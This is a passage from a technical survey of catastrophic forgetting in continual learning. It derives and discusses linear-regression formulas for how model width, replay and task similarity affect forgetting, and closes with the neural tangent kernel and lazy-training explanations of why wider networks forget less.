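$$\mathbb{E}[F_2] = -\,r(1-r)\|w_1^*\|^2 + \frac{n}{p}\|w_1^*-w_2^*\|^2 + \frac{nr\sigma^2}{p-n-1}$$

The first term is negative because task 2's examples also correct some of the error that remained after task 1. This correction has its full effect only if the two tasks have the same true weights. The second term is the error added by any difference between those weights, and it is proportional to $n/p$. The third is the noise that task 2 adds, minus the part of task 1's noise that task 2 overwrites.

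For $T$ tasks, repeated use of the same rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F_T]=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[(r^T-r^i)\|w_i^*\|^2+\sum_{j>i}^{T}c_{ij}\|w_i^*-w_j^*\|^2+\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-1}(r^i-r^T)\Big]$$

with $c_{ij}=(1-r)(r^{T-i}-r^{j-i}+r^{T-j})$. The average final error over all tasks, which Lin and colleagues call the generalisation error, is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_T]=\frac{r^T}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|w_i^*\|^2+\frac{1-r}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}r^{T-i}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\|w_k^*-w_i^*\|^2+\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-1}(1-r^T).$$

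The first part of $G_T$ is what the model never learned, the second is interference between tasks, and the third is noise. Recent tasks contribute more to the interference because each new task multiplies the influence of earlier ones by $r$. Both formulas require $p \ge n+2$.

The table below uses two tasks with 100 examples each, noise variance 0.1, and perpendicular true weight vectors of length 1, so $\|w_1^*-w_2^*\|^2=2$.

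| | $p=200$ | $p=2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of task 1's remaining error | −0.2500 | −0.0475 |
| Difference between true weights | 1.0000 | 0.1000 |
| Noise | 0.0505 | 0.0050 |
| **Forgetting** | **0.8005** | **0.0575** |
| Task 1 error after task 1 | 0.6010 | 0.9553 |
| Task 1 error after task 2 | 1.4015 | 1.0128 |
| Average final error | 1.1515 | 1.0103 |

Using ten times as many features reduces forgetting by a factor of 14, but the larger model had learned very little that it could forget. It brought task 1's error down only to 0.96, while a model whose weights are all zero has an error of 1 on each task. Lin and colleagues' formulas support this explanation, because as $p$ grows the error after task 1 tends to $\|w_1^*\|^2$, the error of a model that has learned nothing. They suggest instead that a model with more parameters has a larger memory and can keep everything it has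 learned.

Without noise, and with true weights of length 1, training on task 1 reduces its error by $n/p$, and training on task 2 then raises it by $(n/p)(\|w_1^*-w_2^*\|^2-r)$. Dividing the increase by the initial reduction gives the fraction of the improvement that is lost, $\|w_1^*-w_2^*\|^2-1+n/p$. For perpendicular true weights, this fraction is 150% at $p=200$ and 105% at $p=2{,}000$, and it never falls below 100%. If the true weights are 60° apart, so that the squared distance between them is 1, the fraction falls from 50% to 5% over the same range of $p$.

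This result differs from Goldfarb and Hand's because the two models assume different data. In Goldfarb and Hand's model, each extra feature is another noisy view of the same $d$ hidden variables, so the learner can still generalise when $p$ is large, and the rotation moves the two tasks' inputs into nearly separate subspaces. In Lin and colleagues' model, the true weights keep a fixed length while the inputs spread over more and more unrelated features. When $p$ is far above $n$, a new test input has almost no overlap with the training inputs from the same task. Both tasks also draw their inputs from the same distribution, so neither has directions of its own. Real images seem closer to Goldfarb and Hand's model in that they have a simpler structure beneath their pixels, and the wider networks in the previous section learned each task at least as well as the narrow ones.

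Noise affects the choice of $p$ mostly near the threshold. With $p=102$ in the same example, task 1's error is already 10.0 after task 1, ten times that of the untrained model, and rises to 12.2 after task 2. The forgetting of 2.1 looks moderate compared with the error before task 2. Below the threshold, when $n \ge p+2$, the last task determines all the weights, and forgetting is the average squared distance between its true weights and those of the earlier tasks, which would be 2 in this example.

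More parameters can also raise the final error. If the two tasks have identical true weights, the average final error in the example is 0.40 at $p=200$ and 0.91 at $p=2{,}000$. Training on the second task reduces error on the first by 0.20 at $p=200$ and by 0.04 at $p=2{,}000$. Lin and colleagues find a low point in error at intermediate $p$, which they call a "descent floor", when tasks are similar and noise is low.

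### Do neural networks follow the formulas?

Lin and colleagues tested their formulas on a five-layer convolutional network. In each task, the network had to classify whether an MNIST digit belonged to a given set. Each task had 200 training images, and training lasted 600 epochs. They varied the order of the tasks and the overlap between the sets but kept the network the same size, so the experiment doesn't test the role of $p$.

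With two tasks, forgetting fell as the sets shared more digits, as the formula for $F_2$ implies, but with four tasks it rose when the first two shared more digits. Lin and colleagues derive the same reversal from the coefficient $c_{12}$, which they take to be negative. But for four tasks $c_{12}=(1-r)\,r\,(r^2+r-1)$, which is negative only when $p$ is below about $2.6n$. Their network presumably had far more than 2.6 parameters per image, so the experiment may have matched the theory for another reason.

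Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied network width using ten tasks from CIFAR-100. They widened a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and, in a separate experiment, a small network on top of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18. As the networks widened, test loss rose to a peak and then fell, and the peak depended on how many old examples the learner stored. Heavily overparameterised networks forgot less and also benefited less from stored examples.

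### What replay adds, and what it leaves

The linear model can include replay too. Suppose the learner keeps $m$ of task 1's $n$ examples and fits them together with task 2's, starting from the weights it reached on task 1. For noiseless labels and true weights of equal length, Banayeeanzade and colleagues find that forgetting averages

$$\mathbb{E}[F_2]=\frac{n}{p}\left(1+\frac{m}{p-n-m-1}\right)\|w_1^*-w_2^*\|^2-\frac{n}{p-m}\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)\|w_1^*\|^2.$$

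When $m=0$, this is Lin and colleagues' formula without noise. Storing examples enlarges the negative term, which reduces forgetting, but it also increases the forgetting caused by the difference between the tasks. The table gives forgetting for $n=100$ and true weights of length 1. Negative values mean that learning task 2 improved performance on task 1.

| Squared distance between true weights | $p=300$, none stored | $p=300$, all 100 stored | $p=2{,}000$, none stored | $p=2{,}000$, all 100 stored |
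|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.222 | −0.333 | −0.048 | −0.050 |
| 0.3 | −0.122 | −0.132 | −0.033 | −0.034 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 1.007 | 0.053 | 0.056 |

Replay helps when the tasks are similar. When they are very different and $p$ is small, it more than doubles the forgetting, because the model has to satisfy 200 conflicting equations with few spare dimensions. At $p=2{,}000$, replay makes little difference. Width had a similar but weaker effect in the Split CIFAR-100 networks of Mirzadeh and colleagues, where experience replay removed slightly less forgetting from the widest network than from the narrowest.

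Dissimilar tasks are harmed partly because the network trains on everything at once. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with learning the new task first and then revisiting the old ones one at a time. Forgetting tends to zero under both schedules as $p$ grows. At finite $p$, revisiting the tasks separately causes less forgetting if their true weights are far enough apart, while mixing them is better if the tasks are similar and noise is low. Deng and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with a hybrid schedule that replays most old tasks alongside the new one, then revisits the least similar task separately at the end. On five tasks from Split CIFAR-100, the hybrid lowered forgetting from 14.6 to 11.3 points.

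*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that, when data consist of signal and noise, a learner that replays all its old examples can still forget a task if the noise accumulated from later tasks outweighs that task's signal.

He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, studied how the best amount of replay depends on the size of the model. With $s$ stored examples, noiseless labels and $q=(n+s)/p$, their formula for two tasks is

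$$\mathbb{E}[F_2]=q\,\|w_1^*-w_2^*\|^2-q(1-q)\|w_1^*\|^2.$$

For similar tasks, this first falls and then rises as $s$ increases. If the true weights have length 1 and their squared distance is $D^2<1$, its minimum is $-(1-D^2)^2/4$, at $q=(1-D^2)/2$. Beyond that point, more stored examples make forgetting worse. Because $q$ is a fraction of $p$, a larger model needs more stored examples to reach the minimum.

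The position of this minimum is doubtful. The formula is Lin and colleagues' result with $n+s$ in place of $n$, which in effect counts the stored examples as extra examples of the current task. The formula therefore disagrees with the exact one from Banayeeanzade and colleagues. For $p=2{,}000$ and 100 stored examples, it multiplies the squared distance between the true weights by 0.10 instead of 0.053. Another conclusion by He and colleagues, that replay has no effect on forgetting below the interpolation threshold, seems wrong, because a least-squares fit to plenty of examples from both tasks, in equal numbers, should settle about halfway between the two true solutions, cutting task 1's error to roughly a quarter.

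The exact formula does have a minimum, but it is shallow. With $p=300$, $n=100$ and a squared distance of 0.3, forgetting falls from −0.122 with no stored examples to −0.136 with 77, then rises slightly to −0.132 with all 100.

He and colleagues also found diminishing returns from replay in neural networks. When they split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into two tasks each, the loss-based measure of forgetting fell and then rose as the buffer grew. Replay also made new tasks harder to learn. After training on a sequence of 20 tasks from TinyImageNet, the error on the last task was 1.01 without replay and 1.27 with a 50% buffer. On CIFAR-10, average forgetting by the same measure was 3.60 for a small convolutional network, 2.40 for ResNet-18 and 2.17 for ResNet-50, but these networks differ in depth and design as well as size.

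## How does similarity between tasks change the benefit?

Extra parameters protect an earlier task well when the next task has very different inputs, but less well when the two tasks partly overlap. Goldfarb and colleagues calculated the joint effect of similarity and overparameterisation exactly for linear regression. Near the interpolation threshold, the least similar tasks cause the most forgetting. In very large models, tasks that are about half alike cause the most, and enlarging the model further does not remove this forgetting.

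### A theorem about partly rotated tasks

Task 1 can have any data matrix $X$ with $p$ features and rank $d$, as long as some weight vector $w^*$ fits its labels $y$ exactly. Task 2 keeps the labels but has inputs $XO$, where

$$O = Q_p\begin{bmatrix} Q_m & 0\\ 0 & I_{p-m}\end{bmatrix}Q_p^\top$$

and $Q_p$ and $Q_m$ are random orthogonal matrices, meaning rotations that may include a reflection. In effect, $O$ picks a random $m$-dimensional part of the input space, rotates the inputs within it, and leaves the other $p-m$ dimensions alone.

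The fraction $\alpha = m/p$ measures how dissimilar the tasks are. The tasks are identical at $\alpha=0$, and the rotation affects every dimension at $\alpha=1$, as in the model of Goldfarb and Hand (2023). Overparameterisation is again $\beta = 1-d/p$, which is 0 at the interpolation threshold and approaches 1 in very large models.

The weights start at zero, and gradient descent runs to convergence on each task. Task 1's training loss is zero after the first round of training, so forgetting is simply its loss after the second, $F=\|Xw_2-y\|^2$. For $p\ge 4$ and $m\ge 2$, the theorem gives

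$$\max_{X}\frac{\mathbb{E}_O\,F}{\|X\|^2\,\|X^+Xw^*\|^2} = \alpha\Big[2+\beta(\alpha^3-6\alpha^2+11\alpha-8)+\beta^2(-5\alpha^3+22\alpha^2-30\alpha+12)+\beta^3(5\alpha^3-18\alpha^2+20\alpha-6)\Big]+\mathcal{O}(1/p).$$

The expectation is over the random transformation $O$ and the maximum is over all data matrices of rank $d$, so the result describes the worst-case inputs under an average rotation. It holds for every $w^*$.

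In the denominator, $\|X\|$ is the largest singular value of $X$, and $X^+Xw^*$ is the part of $w^*$ that the model learns from task 1. The maximum occurs when the inputs spread evenly over their $d$ directions. The denominator then equals the loss of a model whose weights are all zero, so a value of 1 means the model does as badly on task 1 as if it had never trained. For uneven data, the denominator can be much larger than the untrained model's loss, so the theorem doesn't bound the share of its learning from task 1 that the model loses.

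The table evaluates the formula without its $\mathcal{O}(1/p)$ term.

| Dissimilarity $\alpha$ | $\beta=0$ ($p=d$) | $\beta=0.5$ ($p=2d$) | $\beta=0.9$ ($p=10d$) | $\beta=0.99$ ($p=100d$) | Limit $\beta\to1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.273 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 1.500 | 0.535 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.875 | 0.119 | 0.010 | 0 |

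For fully rotated tasks, increasing $p$ from $10d$ to $100d$ cuts forgetting from 0.119 to 0.010. The same increase has no visible effect at $\alpha=0.5$, where forgetting has already fallen from 1 to 0.061 by $p=10d$ and then stays close to its limit of 0.0625. It dips to about 0.059 near $\beta=0.94$, then rises slightly towards that limit. Overparameterisation still removes most of the forgetting at intermediate similarity, but adding more parameters doesn't remove the rest.

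At $p=10d$, the fully rotated task is still the worst. According to the formula, half-rotated tasks become worse once $p$ exceeds roughly $19d$, so the familiar claim that intermediate similarity is worst applies only to very overparameterised models.

### How the proof works

Write $P=X^+X$ for the projection onto the span of task 1's inputs, and $w_1$ for the weights after task 1. Applying the projection rule for linear regression to the rotated inputs gives

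$$w_2 = w_1 + O^\top P(I-O)\,w_1, \qquad F=\|X\,O^\top P(I-O)\,w_1\|^2.$$

The factor $P(I-O)w_1$ is the error of the old weights on the new task. Multiplying by $O^\top$ turns that error into a weight change along the new inputs, and multiplying by $X$ gives the resulting change in the outputs on the old inputs. Replacing the outer $X$ by $\|X\|P$ cannot decrease the result, and leaves it unchanged when all non-zero singular values are equal. This replacement gives the worst case over data matrices.

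What remains is an average over rotations. A uniformly random $Q_p$ has no preferred directions, so the average is the same whichever $d$-dimensional subspace the inputs span, and we can take it to be the first $d$ coordinate axes. After expanding the square, many terms contain some row of $Q_p$ an odd number of times. These average to zero, because reversing the sign of a row gives an equally likely matrix. The symmetry between the remaining coordinates leaves two quantities to calculate:

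$$\mathbb{E}\big(e_1^\top O^\top P(I-O)e_1\big)^2+(d-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big(e_1^\top O^\top P(I-O)e_2\big)^2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the first two coordinate vectors. Both are averages of polynomials in the entries of random orthogonal matrices, for which exact formulas exist. Goldfarb and colleagues obtain a long expression valid for any allowed $p$, $d$ and $m$, and keeping its leading terms gives the theorem. As a check, they applied 1,000 random transformations to a single data matrix, and the average forgetting matched the prediction.

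### Why the worst case moves

At the interpolation threshold, where $p=d$, task 2 has exactly one solution, $O^\top w^*$. Training on task 2 erases any part of the task 1 solution that this one doesn't share. The squared distance between the two solutions averages $2\alpha\|w^*\|^2$, so forgetting is $2\alpha$ and grows steadily with dissimilarity. At $\alpha=1$ the model loses its correct outputs on task 1 and gains unrelated ones, which together make its task 1 loss twice that of an untrained model. No training method could fit task 2 exactly and avoid this forgetting.

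A model with many spare dimensions doesn't have to replace its old solution. If $d$ is tiny compared with $p$, each input keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its overlap with its original version, and its overlap with the other inputs changes little. The one-input result $c^2(1-c)^2$ from the previous section then applies with $c=1-\alpha$, and the squared loss, as a share of an untrained model's, is

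$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2.$$

Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting because the network has little to correct. Very different tasks also cause little forgetting, because the correction barely changes the network's outputs on the old inputs. A half-rotated task causes more forgetting because it requires a moderate correction, half of which carries over to the old inputs. Adding dimensions doesn't reduce this forgetting, since the rotation preserves an overlap of $1-\alpha$ however many dimensions there are.

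For fully rotated tasks the only overlap is accidental. Setting $\alpha=1$ in the theorem gives

$$\frac{d}{p}+2\Big(\frac{d}{p}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{d}{p}\Big)^3,$$

which is close to $d/p$ in large models. Doubling the number of features then roughly halves the forgetting.

### Angles between tasks

Evron and colleagues had also found that intermediate similarity is worst, using the principal angles between the tasks' input spans. For two tasks with a single non-zero angle $\theta$, the loss after one round of training, averaged over both tasks, is at most

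$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta.$$

Worst-case forgetting peaks at 1/8, when the angle between the two tasks is 45°. It is the maximum over all pairs of tasks at a given angle and all choices of labels for which one weight vector of length at most 1 solves both tasks, rather than an average over random tasks.

Goldfarb and colleagues' large-model formula peaks when the inputs are half-rotated. An input and its half-rotated copy have a cosine of 0.5, so they are 60° apart. This angle differs from the one at which Evron and colleagues' bound peaks because the two results treat labels differently. The bound allows for the least favourable labels, which turn out to be zero for every example in task 1, whereas the rotated tasks have the same labels.

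The two papers seem to disagree near the threshold, where Goldfarb and colleagues find that the most dissimilar tasks are worst, while Evron and colleagues find that tasks of intermediate similarity are. Goldfarb and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of random rotations. With one input per task and only two dimensions, a completely random rotation, their most dissimilar case, leaves the inputs about 45° apart on average, which is the worst angle for Evron and colleagues. In a space of many dimensions, it leaves them almost perpendicular, which is nearly harmless.

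At the threshold $p=d$, both tasks' inputs span the whole space, so every principal angle is zero. Evron and colleagues' theorem would then imply no forgetting, but it applies only when one weight vector solves both tasks, and two different rotated tasks generally have no such solution at this threshold.

### Partly shuffled digits

The theorem concerns training loss under the least favourable inputs. To see whether test error follows the same pattern, Goldfarb and colleagues simulated Goldfarb and Hand's hidden-variable model with 500, 1,000 and 3,000 features, averaging over 100 runs. Forgetting was greatest for fully rotated tasks with 500 features, but for tasks of intermediate similarity with 3,000. They reused the settings of an earlier simulation with 100 training examples, and for that number the formula gives a switch at about 1,900 features.

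The next experiment tested neural networks on a version of Permuted MNIST, suggested by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, that shuffles only a central square of each 28-by-28 image. The side of the square ranges from 0, which leaves the tasks identical, to 28, which shuffles the whole image. The experiment also used EMNIST, a harder collection of handwritten letters with 26 classes. Two-layer networks of width 400 trained on up to four tasks, with 100 epochs of plain stochastic gradient descent per task and no dropout. The results are averages over ten runs.

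Forgetting rose and then fell as the square grew, peaking at sides of about 16 to 24 pixels. Such squares contain between 33% and 73% of the image's pixels, a range that includes the theorem's $\alpha=0.5$. The match is only rough, because the digits sit in the middle of mostly blank images, and a square of side 20 already covers nearly all of a digit. The side of the square still seems to be a sensible measure of similarity for these networks, because the network's parameter gradients at an original image and at its shuffled version became steadily less correlated as the side grew.

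For comparison, the experiment also used narrower networks, with width 20 for the digits and 40 for the letters. Goldfarb and colleagues chose these widths because the networks could still fit the training data and performed about as well as the wide ones on a single task. In the narrow networks, forgetting fell less at the largest squares, so intermediate and fully shuffled tasks were about equally difficult. This agrees with the theorem's direction, although forgetting did not rise steadily, as it does in the formula at the threshold. The width-20 network has about 16,000 parameters for 60,000 training images, so by a simple count it is not overparameterised.

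These experiments give reasonable support to the claim that network size changes the level of task similarity at which forgetting is worst. But they tested only two widths per dataset, which is too few to show whether forgetting at intermediate similarity stops falling as a network gets wider.

If the floor carries over to networks, fully permuted tasks are close to a best case for overparameterisation. Width should then help more on standard Permuted MNIST than on tasks that partly share inputs, as those in most natural sequences probably do. This might help explain why Ramasesh and colleagues saw almost no effect of width on two halves of CIFAR-10, but none of these studies varied width and similarity together on photographs.

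### Similarity as the network represents it

Ramasesh and colleagues reached the intermediate-similarity finding in 2020, after two of their experiments on CIFAR-10 appeared to conflict. In one, a network learned to distinguish two animals or two objects, such as a cat from a horse or a ship from a truck, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less when both pairs were animals or both were objects. In the other experiment, the network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and then learned two classes that were both animals or both objects. This time it forgot more about the classes that resembled the new task.

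In their explanation, similarity depends on both the images and what the network has learned to represent. Training a network only to distinguish cats from horses doesn't require it to represent ships differently from animals. All the new tasks are therefore fairly similar in its representation, and the less similar ones cause more forgetting. The four-class task forces the network to separate animals from objects, which puts the dissimilar classes far enough apart to protect them from forgetting.

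A simplified model makes this more precise. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that later layers change most during the second task, so they froze the features $g_\mu$ learned on task 1 and trained only the final layer. One training step then changes the output on an old example $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L(f(x'),y')}{\partial f}, \qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x'),$$

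where $x'$ runs over the new task's training examples, $y'$ is the label of $x'$ and $\eta$ is the step size. If the old and new examples have no features in common, $\Theta$ is zero and the network forgets nothing. If the two tasks have identical data, $\Theta$ is large, but the step only continues the original training. Harmful changes require shared features together with a new task that still demands different outputs.

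Ramasesh and colleagues tested this account by changing the representation. During the first two-class task, they added a third category, "other", of images from classes that appeared in neither task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it then forgot less of the first task while learning the second. Because the two tasks stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that forgetting depends on the representation as well as the choice of images.

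They also varied similarity continuously. After training with the "other" category, they built the second task from blends of old and new examples:

$$x=\lambda x^{(2)}+(1-\lambda)x^{(1)}, \qquad y=\lambda y^{(2)}+(1-\lambda)y^{(1)}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the network continues training on task 1, and at $\lambda=1$ it trains only on the new task. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values. The blends are a somewhat awkward test because they are superimposed images rather than natural ones, and a small $\lambda$ also means a lot of further training on the old task. In a more natural experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues used six broad categories from CIFAR-100, replacing the species in two mammal categories and leaving the other four categories unchanged. Of those four, the network forgot large carnivores more than vehicles, food containers or electrical devices.

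### Shared labels, conflicting labels and repeated tasks

The rotated-task theorem depends on the two tasks having the same labels. If a half-rotated second task reversed every label, it would cause nine times as much forgetting in the large-model limit as one that kept them. As in the one-input example with opposite labels, forgetting would be greatest when the two tasks had identical inputs, rather than at an intermediate similarity, and extra dimensions could not reduce it there.

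*Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (2024) uses a linear model with hidden structure to separate the similarity of tasks' input features from the similarity of their readouts, the rules that turn features into outputs. Similar features with dissimilar readouts are catastrophic for both retaining the old task and transferring knowledge to the new one, while dissimilar features with similar readouts are relatively benign.

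It also explains why the two-task formula of Lin and colleagues has no intermediate peak. Both of their tasks draw on the same inputs, so the tasks conflict more as their true weights get further apart. In the rotated-task model, the distance between solutions also grows with $\alpha$, but the inputs change too, which eventually protects the old task in a large model. Lin and colleagues suggest that the "intermediate similarity" of earlier studies corresponds to tasks that share features but use them in opposite ways. That fits the frozen-feature account, but it can't explain the peak for rotated tasks, where half-rotated solutions have a positive average correlation.

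Whether the tasks can be solved exactly also matters. Goldfarb and colleagues measure forgetting by the training loss on task 1, which is already zero before task 2 begins, so their measure cannot show task 2 improving performance on task 1. Lin and colleagues' formulas for test error allow such an improvement when the tasks are similar.

The theorem covers only two tasks, each learned once, and repetition changes the answer. For two tasks that alternate, Evron and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss after $k$ rounds of training, counting each visit to a task as one round, is

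$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta$$

when the tasks have one non-zero angle. The most harmful angle satisfies $\cos^2\theta=(k-1)/k$. It is 45° after one visit to each task but only about 18° after five visits to each, by which time the worst loss has fallen from 0.125 to 0.019. Nearly aligned tasks disturb each other least at first, but each visit also brings the weights only slightly closer to a shared solution. Tasks at a wider angle start with more forgetting and recover from it faster.

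## What changes inside a wider network that could reduce forgetting?

In a wider network, the gradients of different tasks are closer to perpendicular, a smaller share of the gradient entries are large, and the weights move less relative to their size. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured all three trends and proposed them as explanations for reduced forgetting. The theory of very wide networks supports the first explanation more than the other two, because tiny weight changes can greatly change a wide network's outputs. In that theory, forgetting depends on how much correcting the output for a new example also changes the outputs for old ones, and extra width reduces this effect only in some cases.

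### Gradients closer to perpendicular

Suppose a network with weights $w$ takes one gradient step on task 2 and reaches $w'=w-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_2(w)$. By the mean value theorem, some point $\tilde w$ on the line between $w$ and $w'$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_1(w')-\mathcal{L}_1(w)=-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_1(\tilde w)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_2(w).$$

The step leaves task 1's loss unchanged if these two gradients are perpendicular and raises it if they point in broadly opposite directions. If their inner product never exceeds $\epsilon/\eta$ in absolute value for weights within one step of each other, a single step raises task 1's loss by at most $\epsilon$.

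To test this idea, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient of task 1's loss at the weights reached after task 1 and the gradient of each later task's loss at the weights reached after that task. The angle was closer to 90° in wider networks, on both the rotated digits and the split photographs. The same trend appeared when they used task 2 as the reference. The number of parameters alone probably doesn't explain the trend, because even in the smallest digit network, with 26,500 parameters, two random directions would typically be within half a degree of perpendicular. Larger departures therefore reflect something the gradients share.

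The measurement doesn't quite match the equation, which uses both gradients at nearly the same weights while the network is learning task 2. The measured gradients come from different weights, each taken after training had reduced that task's loss. At that point a gradient is usually small and comes mostly from the examples the network still gets wrong. The angle also leaves out the gradients' lengths, which affect the inner product just as much.

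### Fewer large gradient entries

The inner product is a sum over weights, so a weight with a zero gradient on task 2 contributes nothing to it. Let $k$ be the number of non-zero entries in task 2's gradient and $g$ the size of the largest. Let $b$ be the size of the largest entry in task 1's gradient anywhere within the step. The sum then has at most $k$ terms, each no larger than $bg$, which gives

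$$\mathcal{L}_1(w')-\mathcal{L}_1(w)\le \eta\,k\,b\,g.$$

The published version of this inequality omits $g$, so it is reliable only when no entry of task 2's gradient exceeds 1.

Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted the sizes of the entries in task 2's gradient just before training on that task. Wider networks had a larger share of small entries, which they describe as greater sparsity. However, the inequality counts only entries that are exactly zero, and entries get smaller anyway when a gradient of the same length is spread over more weights. The widest digit network has about 220 times as many parameters as the narrowest, so spreading alone would make a typical entry about 15 times smaller.

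Smaller entries of this kind do not protect against forgetting. If gradients of lengths $G_1$ and $G_2$ both spread evenly over $k$ weights, then $b=G_1/\sqrt{k}$ and $g=G_2/\sqrt{k}$, and the bound is $\eta G_1G_2$ for every $k$. A better test would compare, across widths, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in its largest entries, for example the top 1%.

### Weights that move a shorter distance

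The third explanation covers a whole task instead of one step. If training on task 2 moves the weights a distance $D=\|w_2-w_1\|$, the mean value theorem gives

$$\mathcal{L}_1(w_2)-\mathcal{L}_1(w_1)\le D\max_{\|w-w_1\|\le D}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_1(w)\|.$$

In Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments, wider networks stayed substantially closer to their task 1 weights during later tasks. But they measured relative distance, whereas the inequality uses absolute distance. Under the usual initialisation, the norm of the full weight vector is about seven times as large in a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units as in one with two hidden layers of 32. If both networks moved the same absolute distance, the wide network's relative distance would be only about a seventh of the narrow one's.

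Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this objection and replied that deeper networks also have more parameters but don't show the same trend. This check is fairly weak because going from two to eight hidden layers of 128 units only about doubles the length of the weight vector.

### Why very wide networks behave like linear models

The idea that wide networks barely move comes from the theory of lazy training. Write $f(x;w)$ for the network's output on input $x$. For weights near the starting point $w_0$,

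$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the entries of $\nabla f(x;w_0)$. It is linear in the weights, although usually not in the input. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) defines lazy training as training in which the network behaves like this approximation.

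One gradient step on an example $x'$ with label $y'$ and loss $\frac12(f(x')-y')^2$ moves the weights by $\eta\,(y'-f(x'))\nabla f(x')$. To first order, the output on any other input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\eta\,K(x,x')\,(y'-f(x')),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, $K$ approaches a fixed limit and stays constant during training.

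A network with one hidden layer of $n$ units has the output $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\varphi(u_j\cdot x)$, where $\varphi$ is the nonlinearity. Under the standard parameterisation, the output weights $a_j$ start at random values with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt n$, while the typical size of the hidden activations $\varphi(u_j\cdot x)$ doesn't depend on $n$.

The gradient with respect to $a_j$ is the activation. There are $n$ of these, so $K(x,x)$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the learning rate has to shrink as $1/n$ to keep training stable. Each $a_j$ then moves by about $1/n$, but all $n$ changes move the output in the same direction, so their total effect doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Each output weight changes by about $1/\sqrt n$ of its starting value.

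The hidden weights $u_j$ move even less, because their gradients contain the small factor $a_j$. The activations therefore hardly change, so the features of the linear model stay nearly constant and the approximation remains accurate throughout training.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) extended this result to networks of any depth in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, and showed it also holds under the standard parameterisation. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative weight change shrank as $1/\sqrt n$ in the first and last layers and as $1/n$ in the layers between them.

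Width is only one way to make training lazy. If we multiply a network's output by a large factor $\alpha$ but keep its starting output near zero, the weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far. The error of the linear approximation, roughly $\alpha\times(1/\alpha)^2$, also falls as $1/\alpha$. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* uses such a factor to show that almost any parametric model can train lazily. Conversely, Graldi and colleagues point out that some parameterisations keep a network out of the lazy regime however wide it is.

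Practical networks may be far from the lazy limit. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) measured how far the weights moved from initialisation over a sequence of tasks. The relative distance approached zero as width grew in shallow networks on Rotated MNIST, but it stayed large in ten-layer WideResNets, even beyond the widths used in practice. The linear theory therefore describes the digit experiments better than the photograph ones. Even the digit experiments depart from the theory, which requires the learning rate to be reduced in proportion to width. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead picked each network's learning rate from a short list according to its results.

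### Short movements can still cause forgetting

Small weight changes don't guarantee little forgetting, because the network still has to change its outputs enough to learn task 2. In the one-layer example, the total distance the weights move shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, while the length of the output's gradient grows as $\sqrt n$. Their product stays about the same, so the distance inequality doesn't predict less forgetting in wider networks.

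For a lazy network, we can calculate the change exactly by using the projection rule from linear regression, with gradients in place of inputs. Let the rows of $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ be the gradients at the two tasks' training inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $K_{12}=\Phi_1\Phi_2^\top$ and $K_{22}=\Phi_2\Phi_2^\top$, with $K_{22}$ invertible. Training on task 2 until it fits the labels $y_2$ makes the smallest weight change that removes the errors:

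$$\Delta w=\Phi_2^\top K_{22}^{-1}\big(y_2-f(x_2)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network after task 1. Multiplying by $\Phi_1$ gives the change in its outputs on task 1:

$$K_{12}K_{22}^{-1}\big(y_2-f(x_2)\big).$$

The last factor is the network's remaining error on task 2, and $K_{12}$ determines how much of the correction carries over to task 1.

If each task has one input, with $K(x_1,x_1)=K(x_2,x_2)=\kappa$ and $K(x_1,x_2)=c\kappa$, then training on task 2 changes the output on $x_1$ by $c\,(y_2-f(x_2))$ and moves the weights a distance $|y_2-f(x_2)|/\sqrt\kappa$. Suppose $c=0.5$ and the outputs start at zero, as in the regression example with opposite labels. Task 2 must lower the output on $x_2$ by 1.5, which lowers the output on $x_1$ from 1 to 0.25. The weights move 0.15 if $\kappa=100$ and only 0.015 if $\kappa=10{,}000$, but the network forgets the same amount in both cases.

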